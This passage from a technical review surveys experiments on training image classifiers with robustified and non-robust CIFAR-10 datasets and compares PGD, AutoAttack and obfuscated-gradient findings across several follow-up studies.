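| SVHN | Standard, robustified images | 66.3% | 37.5% | 12.7% | 1.6% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | – | 82.1% | 63.2% | 15.9% |

On CIFAR-10, standard training on robustified images gives about half the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 3/255, but the benefit almost disappears by 8/255. At the radius used to train the source model, standard training on the 2019 dataset reached 31% of adversarial training's robust accuracy, and on the 2026 dataset 3%. The two experiments used different norms, so the gap doesn't mean that either went wrong. The results do show that the benefit can be limited to attacks much smaller than those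 the source model can withstand.

The 2.0% is, if anything, too high, because the attack was targeted. It pushed each image towards one chosen wrong class, which is usually harder than pushing it towards whichever wrong class is nearest. The adversarially trained network's 61.6% also looks high compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured at the same ε with a twenty-step untargeted attack, though their network had a different architecture.

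Robustified images are not always much better than SAM, a general-purpose change to the training method. On SVHN, their advantage is only 2.3 points at 3/255, but 8.1 points at 5/255. SAM is also much easier to set up, since it needs no robust source model or rebuilt images. On CIFAR-10, however, SAM barely helps, while robustified images help a great deal at 3/255.

The 2026 study also examined what the successful attacks exploited. For each attacked network, it trained four more in the same way from different random starting weights, then measured how much each adversarial example changed the average output of those four. A large change suggests that the attack altered a feature that such networks generally learn, while a small one suggests a blind spot peculiar to the attacked network. The measure is scaled so that 1 is the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes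 involved.

At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the CIFAR-10 network trained on robustified images scored below 0.1. Most therefore exploited shared features, and the paper concludes that non-robust features had come back. At 3/255 the share was 40.3%, close to the 39.6% for a network with ordinary training on the original photographs. The four comparison networks had presumably trained on the same robustified images, so the shared features could include oddities from the rebuilding as well as patterns from real photographs.

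A second test rebuilt the training images again, using the new network as the source model. The resulting images looked like their starting images, as images rebuilt from a non-robust source do. The evidence for this resemblance is sample pictures rather than a measurement, but it fits the attack results. After standard training on robustified images, the network's representation seems closer to a standard network's than to the original source model's.

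Their explanation is that a dataset does not determine which features a network will use, because features also depend on how the network processes its input. A robust feature may itself consist of many useful non-robust ones, as Springer and colleagues proposed, and standard training can learn to rely on those. This would help explain why removing non-robust features from the images gives only part of the robustness that adversarial training gives. Adversarial training penalises reliance on non-robust features at every update, while a fixed set of images discourages it only to the extent that those features are missing from the images.

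### Larger photographs and road scenes

Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet. After searching over training settings, they settled on a constant learning rate of 0.01, a batch size of 128, and data augmentation. They published the accuracies only as a bar chart without numbers, which is too little to work out what share of adversarial training's robustness the new network recovered. The detailed evidence therefore comes mostly from 32-by-32-pixel images.

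Deoli, Vierling and Kumar (2024) got discouraging results when they applied the method to off-road driving in *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks*. They studied *semantic segmentation*, in which a network labels every pixel of a scene, for example as vegetation or track. They merged two collections of off-road photographs into 1,442 images with ten classes and used 794 of them for training. For each of two segmentation networks, U-Net and LinkNet, they trained one source model against $\ell_2$ attacks and one against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which gave four robustified datasets.

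They scored the networks by *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of pixels that the prediction and the correct answer both assign to a class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. A perfect score is 1. After standard training on the original images, both networks reached 0.69 on the validation images. After standard training on the robustified images, they scored between 0.57 and 0.60, and the validation loss was roughly six times as high. Scores on the training images were about the same as before, at 0.68 to 0.72, so the networks had fitted the robustified images well enough, but less of what they learned carried over to real images, much as on CIFAR-10.

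Deoli and colleagues called even these scores misleading, because the predicted maps looked wrong on inspection. They also never attacked the networks trained on robustified images, so the study shows a loss of clean performance but gives no evidence about robustness. They did attack the standard networks, and U-Net's IoU on the test images fell to 0.48 under $\ell_2$ PGD and 0.39 under $\ell_\infty$ PGD.

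They blamed the small dataset and the many ambiguous classes in each scene. They also thought that the 2019 work had concentrated on two-class problems, but only its theory did, and its CIFAR-10 experiments used ten classes. The way they rebuilt the images may also have contributed. They ran 100 steps of length 0.1, compared with 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10. In the $\ell_2$ case that can move an image by at most 10, which may be too little to turn one road scene into another. Segmentation also requires more precise rebuilding than classification, because a rebuilt road has to line up with its label map pixel by pixel, while a rebuilt frog can be anywhere in the picture and still fit the label "frog".

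## The contrasting datasets built from non-robust features

An optimiser has changed the pixels of robustified images using a trained network, and the images retain traces of an unrelated photograph. Any of these differences from ordinary photographs might make a new network harder to attack. To test whether the source model's robustness was responsible, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a source model given standard training, which produced the *non-robust dataset*.

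### The same procedure with a standard source model

The team trained a new ResNet-50 on the non-robust dataset, using standard training with the same settings as for the robustified images. It reached 87.68% clean accuracy, 2.28 points more than the network trained on robustified images, but its robust accuracy was only 0.82% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25 and 0% at 0.5.

The images look like their starting photographs, not their targets. Goh's formula for weighted sums gives a reason. Suppose a feature averages $+\rho$ in one class and $-\rho$ in the other, and changes by at most $s$ per unit of $\ell_2$ distance. Moving an image from one average to the other takes a distance of $2\rho/s$. This distance is less than $2\varepsilon$ for a non-robust feature, because $\varepsilon s$ exceeds $\rho$, and always more than $2\varepsilon$ for a robust one. For $\varepsilon=0.5$, the distance for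 a non-robust feature is less than 1, or under five steps on the 0–255 scale if the change is spread evenly over the pixel values.

A standard network relies on both robust and non-robust features, but gradient descent follows the steepest direction, which changes the non-robust ones. It can replace the ship's activations with the frog's while the image still looks like a ship. The formula covers one linear feature, not the 2,048 activations of a deep network, but the results of the distance-limited searches by Engstrom and colleagues agree with it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* capped the distance at 0.5 when building its non-robust CIFAR-10 images and set no cap for the robustified ones.

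To a person, roughly nine in ten labels in the non-robust dataset seem wrong, because the starting photograph has the same class as the target only about one time in ten. The new network trained on this dataset still learned to classify ordinary photographs.

Starting from noise did much worse, with 45.60% clean accuracy and 1.50% robust accuracy at 0.25. Unlike the robustified images started from noise, these did not resemble their targets. Ilyas and colleagues thought the low clean accuracy might come from distribution shift, since the network trained on images quite unlike the test photographs.

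Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested images of this sort on human volunteers. They altered white noise until a standard network's activations matched those for a photograph, then asked people to sort the results into 16 categories. When the match was made at a late layer, people did little better than chance, though the network recognised the images as well as the originals. Other networks also tended to misclassify the images that people struggled with, which suggests that these images contain patterns peculiar to the source model. That may be another reason for the 45.60%, because a new network could learn such patterns and then gain little from them on photographs.

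### What the control rules out

The non-robust images were made with the same optimisation as the robustified ones, and also started from unrelated photographs. Neither step gives robustness by itself, since the control network trained on the non-robust images gained none. It was easier to attack than a network trained on the original photographs, which kept 4.49% accuracy under attack. The feature account predicts a difference in that direction, because the visible content of a non-robust image is almost unrelated to its label, so a network has little but fragile patterns to learn from. However, the gap is under four points and could also come from ordinary variation between training runs.

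Ilyas and colleagues also tried new networks whose architecture differed from the source model's, and report the same results for both datasets. The images therefore can't work by encoding the source model's weights, because those weights would be meaningless in a network with a different architecture.

The control did not match the size of the change, so the two datasets differ in how much the optimiser changed the images as well as in which features it copied. The images started from noise help a little with this problem, because the optimiser had no photograph to preserve and robustness was still only 1.50%. But the network trained on them classified fewer than half the clean images correctly, so it is a poor comparison.

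The control also can't distinguish the effect of purified features from the effect of other information that a source model might pass on. A robust source produced a fairly robust new network and a fragile source produced a fragile one, but distillation would give the same pattern.

### Relabelled images

In the non-robust dataset, each label still belongs to a real target image of that class, even though nobody can see it. For the *relabelled datasets*, Ilyas and colleagues dropped the target image altogether. They took a training photograph $x$ of class $y$, chose a new class $t$, and used PGD to find a small change that made a standard network answer $t$:

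$$x_{\text{adv}}=\underset{\|x'-x\|_2\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\;L(x',t)$$

For CIFAR-10 they set $\varepsilon=0.5$ and took 100 steps of length 0.1. The altered photograph went into the new dataset with the label $t$. They chose $t$ in one of two ways:

- **Random labels.** Each image gets a class drawn uniformly at random, so the visible content has no relation to the new label.
- **Fixed shift.** Each image gets the next class in the list, so every cat becomes a "deer", every deer a "dog", and every truck an "airplane". The visible content now predicts the new label perfectly, but by a rule that is wrong on ordinary test images.

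The toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues shows what standard training should do with a fixed shift of the labels, which for two classes means swapping them. After the attack, the strong coordinate has a correlation of 0.70 with the true label, and the average of the 900 weak coordinates has a correlation of −0.95. Swapping the labels reverses both signs, so the average has a correlation of +0.95 with the new label. A classifier that learns from the average alone will be 99.9% accurate on untouched data, while one that learns from the strong coordinate alone will be 5% accurate because it learns the reversed relationship. Weighting each feature by its correlation, as the simplest loss does if the total weight is limited, gives about 76%, because the fragile average has more influence than the strong coordinate but the strong coordinate still lowers accuracy.

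On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, a network trained on the random-label images scored 63.3% on the ordinary test set, and one trained on the fixed-shift images scored 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%. The CIFAR-10 networks also scored 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a later test set that other researchers collected, so the results are not specific to the usual test images.

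The fixed-shift result is more striking because the network could have learned an easy visible rule but mostly didn't use it. Ilyas and colleagues scored the same network against shifted test labels, which follow the visible rule, and it got 16.2%. The remaining 40.1% of answers fell on the other eight classes, about 5% each. So the visible rule had some influence, but much less than the fragile patterns.

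How far this preference holds depends on the attack. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the fixed-shift experiment with a ResNet-18. With $\ell_2$ perturbations, the new network scored 33.2% on true labels and 27.3% on shifted ones, a much narrower margin than in the original experiment, even though he allowed an $\varepsilon$ of 2.5. With $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 8/255, the order reversed, with 23.7% on true labels and 40.4% on shifted ones. The network still learned from mislabelled images, since 23.7% is well above chance, but the replication did not support a general preference for non-robust features.

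### Why a robust model's perturbations fail

Ilyas and colleagues also made both relabelled datasets with an adversarially trained source model. Accuracy on the ordinary test set fell to 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with the fixed shift.

The source model was trained against changes of exactly the size that the procedure allows. It still classifies 70.90% of test images correctly under an attack that can aim at any wrong class, and aiming at one chosen class is harder. The source model therefore still assigns most of the altered photographs to their original class, and these photographs contain no strong non-robust pattern for the new label. A network trained on the fixed-shift version can learn only the rule that links each image's visible class to its shifted label. It scored 65.5% on shifted test labels and 5.8% on true labels, which is below chance because it had learned to predict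 the shifted labels.

The 25.2% needs a different explanation, because neither the visible content nor any strong fragile pattern correlates with a random label. The likely explanation is that a perturbation too small to flip a robust feature can still shift it slightly. In the toy problem, random labels reduce the strong coordinate's correlation with the label to zero, and an attack that shifts the coordinate by 0.2 towards the new label raises the correlation to 0.2. This correlation is weak but has the right sign, and a classifier that learns it will be 95% accurate on unmodified data.

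Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect in the random-label images made with a *standard* source model. He took ten robust features from a linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier on them alone, which scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compared this with a total accuracy of 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure. Compared with the CIFAR-10 figure of 63.3%, robust features could account for more than a third of the accuracy, and deeper robust features might account for more. The same test on the fixed-shift dataset gave 6.81%, which is below chance, so he found no leakage there. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-shift dataset partly to prevent leakage. Its visible features start out strongly tied to the wrong label, and a small perturbation can't reverse that.

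The random-label result is therefore weaker evidence for non-robust features than its higher score suggests, and the 43.7% is the figure to rely on.

### The datasets side by side

The robustified and non-robust rows give results for images made by starting from other photographs. A dash means that Ilyas and colleagues did not report robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Source model | Size of change | Label | What a person sees | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 ε = 0.25 |
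|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | true | a photograph, correctly labelled | 95.25% | 4.49% |
| Robustified | adversarially trained | no limit; large | target's label kept | something like the target; label looks right | 85.40% | 48.20% |
| Non-robust | standard | no limit; small in practice | target's label kept | the starting photograph; label usually looks wrong | 87.68% | 0.82% |
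| Relabelled, random | standard | at most 0.5 | replaced by a random class | the original photograph; label usually looks wrong | 63.3% | – |
| Relabelled, fixed shift | standard | at most 0.5 | replaced by the next class | the original photograph; label always looks wrong | 43.7% | – |
| Relabelled, random | adversarially trained | at most 0.5 | replaced by a random class | the original photograph; label usually looks wrong | 25.2% | – |
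| Relabelled, fixed shift | adversarially trained | at most 0.5 | replaced by the next class | the original photograph; label always looks wrong | 5.8% | – |

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* replicated these experiments on CIFAR-10 in 2026 and found the same pattern. Training on either the robustified or the non-robust images produced useful classifiers, but only the robustified images produced appreciable robustness. Networks also learned from both relabelled datasets made with a standard model.

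### The role of the data

The robustified and non-robust rows differ by 47 points of robust accuracy, although the architecture, training settings and origin of the labels were the same. This is good evidence that the content of the training images can determine how vulnerable a network becomes, at least at this small radius. The results from the relabelled datasets also show that ordinary adversarial perturbations contain patterns that help classify untouched photographs. If the perturbations were only noise that happened to fool one network, a new network could not have learned anything general from them.

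Nakkiran pointed out that the fixed-shift result implies a way to attack training data. Renaming the classes turns the dataset into one with correct labels and slightly altered images, so someone who can change each CIFAR-10 training image by an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 should be able to make the resulting classifier give a chosen wrong class on 43.7% of test images, even though every training label would look right.

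Not every adversarial example is a feature of the data. Nakkiran built perturbations that fooled one network while ten others, trained separately on the same task, still classified the images correctly. His $\ell_2$ version fooled the attacked network 99.3% of the time. It fooled a freshly trained network 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary PGD. A new network trained on a fixed-shift dataset made with these perturbations learned nothing useful from them. It scored 2.8% on true labels and 70.8% on shifted ones, much like the network trained on a robust model's perturbations.

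He also built a problem with no fragile features in any ordinary sense, in which a network must tell nearly black images from nearly white ones. A simple classifier can withstand $\ell_\infty$ changes of 0.9. After he mislabelled a tenth of the images and trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted almost all of them, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip nearly every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data left the network robust, so the vulnerability came from overfitting to wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues accepted both examples, but said they had claimed only that fixing such bugs would not be enough while useful non-robust features remain.

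Another doubt is that a trained model helped to choose the labels in every relabelled dataset. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a ResNet-18 briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, labelling each with the model's wrong answer and leaving the pixels unchanged. A new network trained only on these images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set, more than the fixed-shift network did. Wallace concluded that the source model's knowledge enters the dataset through its mistakes, as in distillation. Engstrom and colleagues answered that this knowledge consists of features, as their own hypothesis holds, and that it could not help a network classify new photographs unless those features were useful. How useful the features are may depend on the kind of training, since *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* found that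 non-robust images are far less useful for self-supervised learning, which uses no labels, than for ordinary classification.

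## Whether the robustness survives stronger attacks

The robust accuracies given so far for robustified images come from PGD and similar attacks, which all follow the gradients of the network under attack. These attacks can miss nearby adversarial examples, and the checks done in 2019 could not fully rule that out. Two later teams used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that tend to fail in different ways, to test networks trained on robustified images. Their results range from almost no robustness to nearly the level that Ilyas and colleagues reported at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. Most of that spread seems to come from how each team trained its networks.

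### Gradients that lead nowhere

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) named this kind of failure. It examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks designed to work around obfuscated gradients could get past such defences.

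*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists three ways in which a defence can cause it:

- **Shattered gradients.** The defence includes an operation with no usable derivative, or one that is numerically unstable, so the computed gradient is missing or wrong.
- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence changes the network or the input at random, so the gradient differs from one run to the next.
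- **Exploding or vanishing gradients.** The defence often feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next many times over, and the gradient grows or shrinks out of usable range on the way back.

A network trained on robustified images is an ordinary classifier with none of these parts, so if its gradients mislead an attacker, the cause must be the weights it learned.

*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes a common test for obfuscated gradients, which compares white-box attacks, which can see the network's gradients, with black-box attacks, which cannot. White-box attacks should do at least as well because they have more information, so if a black-box attack succeeds where a white-box attack fails, the gradients are probably hiding adversarial examples. A white-box attack that does better is weaker evidence that the gradients hide nothing. In *Gradient Obfuscation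 Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers had begun to treat a list of five such warning signs as a sufficient test, although some cases of obfuscation show none of them.

### How overconfidence starves a cross-entropy attack

A network can also obfuscate its gradients just by being too sure of its answers. Take a classifier with two classes, and let $z_y$ and $z_k$ be its raw scores (its *logits*) for the correct class and the wrong one. The margin is $m=z_y-z_k$. Cross-entropy turns the scores into a probability for the correct class, $p=1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the loss is $-\log p$. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is

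$$\nabla_x L=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\left(\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y\right)$$

The bracketed term is the direction an attacker wants, since moving along it raises the wrong score and lowers the right one. The factor in front depends only on the margin and falls exponentially as the margin grows.

| Margin $m$ | Probability of the correct class | Gradient factor | Gradient factor if all scores are divided by 10 |
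|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 99.9999998% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.12 |
| 100 | 100% to 41 decimal places | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.00005 |

PGD under $\ell_\infty$ uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and under $\ell_2$ it rescales the gradient to a fixed length, so in exact arithmetic a factor of $10^{-44}$ would change nothing. In the usual 32-bit format, however, rounding can make the gradient exactly zero. The number closest to 1 from below is about $6\times10^{-8}$ away, so at margins above roughly 17 the computed probability of the correct class is exactly 1. The term that pushes the image away from the correct class is then zero, and only the much smaller term that pushes it towards the wrong class remains. At a margin of 100 that term is close to the smallest number the format can hold, so multiplying it by a modest pixel gradient also gives zero after rounding, and PGD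 doesn't move the image.

The attack then fails and the image counts as robust, but the last column of the table shows that this has little to do with robustness. Dividing all scores by 10 gives the attack a usable gradient again without changing any of the classifier's decisions, including those on adversarial examples.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a published CIFAR-10 defence with 100 steps of $\ell_\infty$ PGD at a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255). They used 1,000 test images and divided the network's scores by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 before the attack. With the original scores, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved very little. Rescaling the scores was enough to measure the network's robustness much more accurately.

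The Carlini–Wagner loss from the 2019 checks is a difference between two scores, so its gradient is the bracket in the formula above at any margin. Its value still depends on the scale of the scores, and Croce and Hein noted that an extreme rescaling could in principle hide gradients from it too. They proposed the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR), which divides the difference by another difference:

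$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{k\neq y} z_k-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. If the correct class scores 100 and the next two classes score 0 and −20, the DLR is $-100/120$, or about −0.83. If every score shrinks tenfold, to 10, 0 and −2, the DLR is $-10/12$, which is still about −0.83. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, changes neither the network's decision nor the loss, so the gradient stays the same too. An overconfident network is therefore no harder to attack with this loss than a less confident one that gives the same answers.

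### The four attacks in AutoAttack

PGD's second weakness is its fixed step size. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small, and that very small steps don't give better results. A plateau is therefore little indication of how strong the attack is. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with steps of length $2\varepsilon$ and, in a run of 100 steps, checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, APGD halves the step length and resumes from the best point it has found.

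AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with two older attacks:

1. **APGD on cross-entropy** runs 100 steps with the loss that PGD normally uses.
2. **APGD on a targeted DLR loss** aims at nine wrong classes in turn, with 100 steps for each. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong class.
3. **FAB**, short for fast adaptive boundary, looks for the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class, instead of the highest loss within a fixed radius. It also tries nine target classes.
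4. **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random, keeps a change if the network's output gets worse, and may query the network 5,000 times.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The user sets only the norm and the radius, so a poor choice of other settings cannot weaken the attacks.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had claimed, and for 13 classifiers the drop was more than 10 points. On 43 classifiers trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.0% with the cross-entropy loss, 49.5% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 48.5% with DLR. On classifiers trained for $\ell_2$ robustness, the choice of loss made only a marginal difference, which is somewhat reassuring about the 2019 experiment,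 since it used $\ell_2$ attacks. They recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence but did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

### Near-total failure in 2022

In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe used AutoAttack to test networks trained on robustified images. They had been developing their own method of learning a robust training set, and networks trained on those sets looked very robust under PGD but collapsed under AutoAttack. They wanted to know whether the same was true of the 2019 images.

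The team built an $\ell_\infty$ version of the robustified dataset, with 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the source model. They trained four networks on it: a simple network with three convolutional layers, two older and larger image classifiers (AlexNet and VGG11), and ResNet-20, a small relative of the ResNet-50. All figures are averages over three training runs, measured on the ordinary test set.

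| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 4/255 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% | 0.02% | 4.91% |
| AlexNet | 51.62% | 25.64% | 0.02% | 0.98% | 5.98% |
| VGG11 | 61.59% | 34.64% | 0.40% | 3.92% | 19.85% |
| ResNet-20 | 66.29% | 7.35% | 0.00% | 0.02% | 4.12% |

The simple CNN appeared to keep nine tenths of its correct answers under a 20-step PGD attack, with an accuracy of 52.91%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was zero. For comparison, the team adversarially trained the same four architectures. Those networks scored between 24.4% and 39.2% under PGD and between 19.0% and 35.4% under AutoAttack, and none lost more than 5.5 points. The simple CNN's much larger drop means that PGD had not been working on it.

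Tsilivis and colleagues then repeated the test on the $\ell_2$ dataset that Ilyas and colleagues published. This comparison is more important because it uses the 2019 team's own images and almost exactly the same radii, 64/255 (0.251) and 128/255 (0.502).

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, ℓ2 128/255 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 128/255 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 65.25% | 63.73% | 0.47% | 10.42% |
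| AlexNet | 57.07% | 26.58% | 0.62% | 8.11% |
| VGG11 | 68.41% | 47.49% | 6.94% | 26.33% |
| ResNet-20 | 72.36% | 35.71% | 0.19% | 7.21% |

At the smaller radius the four networks kept between 7% and 26% accuracy, whereas the 2019 team measured 48.20% with PGD. Tsilivis and colleagues concluded that models trained on these images "fail to withstand adaptive attacks". That is nearly right for the networks they trained, though at 64/255 VGG11 kept well over a third of its correct answers. Whether the conclusion holds for robustified images in general depends on why the networks failed.

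### What the individual attacks show

The team also ran AutoAttack's four parts separately. These are the results for the public $\ell_2$ dataset, at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 60.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.07% |
| AlexNet | 21.42% | 0.15% | 0.18% | 0.93% |
| VGG11 | 38.46% | 0.95% | 4.42% | 6.31% |
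| ResNet-20 | 0.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.21% |

For the simple CNN, Square Attack found adversarial examples for nearly every image without using gradients, while cross-entropy APGD missed most of them. A black-box attack beating a white-box one is a warning sign. But the DLR and FAB attacks also use gradients, and both succeeded on every image, so the gradients of the network's scores were good. The problem was the cross-entropy loss, which is what we would expect if the network were overconfident.

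ResNet-20 behaved differently. Cross-entropy APGD was already enough to break it, so at this radius its gradients hid nothing and it simply wasn't robust.

The loss and the size of its gradient during training also support the diagnosis. Tsilivis and colleagues tracked both, separately for test images that the simple CNN got right and got wrong. Both shrank towards zero on the correct images and kept growing on the wrong ones. The two-class formula shows why this pattern suggests growing scores. Suppose a network has a margin of 20 on a correctly classified image and −20 on a misclassified one, and further training doubles all its scores without changing either decision. On the correct image the gradient factor falls from $2\times10^{-9}$ to $4\times10^{-18}$. On the misclassified image the loss doubles from about 20 to about 40, and the gradient doubles as well because the factor there is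 already close to 1. In adversarial training, by contrast, the loss fell on both groups of images.

The other measurement was a histogram of the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. The simple CNN trained on robustified images was extremely confident on nearly all test images, although it got about two in five of them wrong. The adversarially trained network's confidence varied across images and was, if anything, too low.

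Long training probably caused the overconfidence. The simple CNN, AlexNet and VGG11 trained for up to 2,000 epochs with Adam and without data augmentation. Once a network labels every training image correctly, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss just by making its scores larger, and long training gives it time to do so. On the dataset that the team learned directly, PGD accuracy began to rise only after about 250 epochs, when the training loss had reached zero. The curves for the robustified images were similar.

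Model selection then made the problem worse. The team chose the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy under PGD. If that accuracy rises because the attack is losing its gradients, this procedure selects the network whose adversarial examples are hardest for PGD to find. The team was trying to give the dataset its best chance, but the procedure favours false robustness over real robustness and might pass over networks with lower PGD scores and higher AutoAttack scores.

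### The 2023 test and its revision

Li and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), ran AutoAttack under conditions closer to the original ones. They built robustified CIFAR-10 images from two ResNet-18 networks, one adversarially trained against $\ell_2$ attacks and the other against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. They trained a new ResNet-18 on each dataset for 50 epochs, with data augmentation, a batch size of 128 and an initial learning rate of 0.1. They then attacked each new network with 1,000 steps of PGD and with AutoAttack.

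Their results exist in two versions that disagree. The version in the conference proceedings supports Tsilivis and colleagues. The other version reports much more robustness, and it appears to be a later revision because it adds an experiment on augmentation. A dash marks a figure that has no clear counterpart in the revision.

| Source model | Attack | PGD, proceedings | AutoAttack, proceedings | AutoAttack, revised |
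|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2-robust | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 15.71% | 3.65% | 18.93% |
| ℓ∞-robust | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 13.96% | 5.03% | 14.14% |
| ℓ2-robust | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 6.36% | 0.54% | 12.37% |
| ℓ∞-robust | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 17.63% | 3.52% | – |

In the first three rows, the revised AutoAttack accuracy is higher than the old PGD accuracy. AutoAttack should be at least as strong as PGD, so switching attacks can't explain the increase, and the team must have tested different networks or different images. The revision gives one directly comparable pair of results, with 14.35% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack. This two-point gap is no bigger than the gaps Tsilivis and colleagues found for adversarially trained networks.

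In the proceedings, Li and colleagues suspected obfuscated gradients and suggested that the robustified images might cause them because they were made by an attack-like optimisation. In the revised version, which also changes the figures, they drop this suggestion and point out that Tsilivis and colleagues had trained without augmentation. To test how much augmentation matters, Li and colleagues trained the same network on the $\ell_2$ robustified images with different random changes: mirroring the images (flip), shifting them by a few pixels (crop) and altering their colours (jitter).

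| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ℓ2 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flip | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Crop | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flip and crop | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flip, crop and jitter | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

Flipping and cropping, which are routine for CIFAR-10, added 4 points of clean accuracy and 11 points of $\ell_2$ robust accuracy. They probably helped by reducing the generalisation gap, which made up about half of the drop from robustified training images to ordinary test images in the 2019 breakdown of losses. Shifting or mirroring 50,000 images acts a little like having more of them.

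The revised figures are more believable than the old ones, mainly because the augmentation experiment shows an orderly pattern across five training runs and its flip-and-crop result agrees with the main table. However, the revised version still has the old 3.52% in one table, and its abstract still describes networks trained on robust features as largely non-robust under AutoAttack.

### Learning without labels

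Li and colleagues also asked whether robustified images help when a network learns its representation without labels. They used three methods of *self-supervised learning*:

- **Contrastive learning** trains a network to recognise that two altered copies of an image come from the same original.
- **Masked image modelling** hides parts of an image and trains a network to fill them in.
- **Diffusion models** learn to predict the noise that someone has added to an image.

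After this training, they trained a linear classifier on top of the representation, using labels on the same dataset. The usefulness scores in the table are higher when that classifier is more accurate on ordinary test images. The last two columns give accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ AutoAttack at 4/255, for training on the original images and on robustified images from the supervised $\ell_\infty$ source.

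| Method | Usefulness, robustified images | Usefulness, non-robust images | AutoAttack, original images | AutoAttack, robustified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 | 0.22% | 0.23% |
| Masked image | 0.896 | 0.307 | 2.33% | 2.73% |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 | 3.41% | 2.54% |
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.00% | 3.52% |

The robustified images were useful for every method, but they made none of the self-supervised networks robust. Building the images from a contrastively trained robust network made no real difference, and the best score for a self-supervised method was 1.28%. These scores were low even with augmentation, which Li and colleagues report using when they trained the linear classifiers. The supervised 3.52% in the bottom row is the old figure that the augmentation experiment puts in doubt.

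This is weaker evidence against the idea that the images alone provide robustness than it seems, because robustification leaves the ship's fragile patterns in the image of the frog and only breaks their link with the label. Supervised training doesn't reward learning patterns that don't predict the label, but self-supervised training doesn't use labels, and a fragile pattern is as useful as any other for recognising two copies of one picture or predicting the noise in it. The account of Ilyas and colleagues therefore gives little reason to expect robustness from self-supervised learning on these images, although they didn't discuss the case.

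The non-robust images show the opposite pattern, with the highest score in the table for supervised learning and much lower scores for the other methods. On Tiny ImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs, they scored 0.645 for supervised learning and at most 0.141 for the others. Li and colleagues also made non-robust images from self-supervised networks. Images made from a contrastive network, starting from noise, gave 60.02% accuracy when another contrastive network trained on them and 18.71% under supervised learning. Li and colleagues concluded that fragile patterns are shortcuts specific to one way of training. In their view, a pattern counts as a real feature only if it is useful across training methods. The 2019 definition is looser and requires only correlation with the label.

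### Why the studies disagree

The table sets the conditions of the three studies side by side for images made with an $\ell_2$ source.

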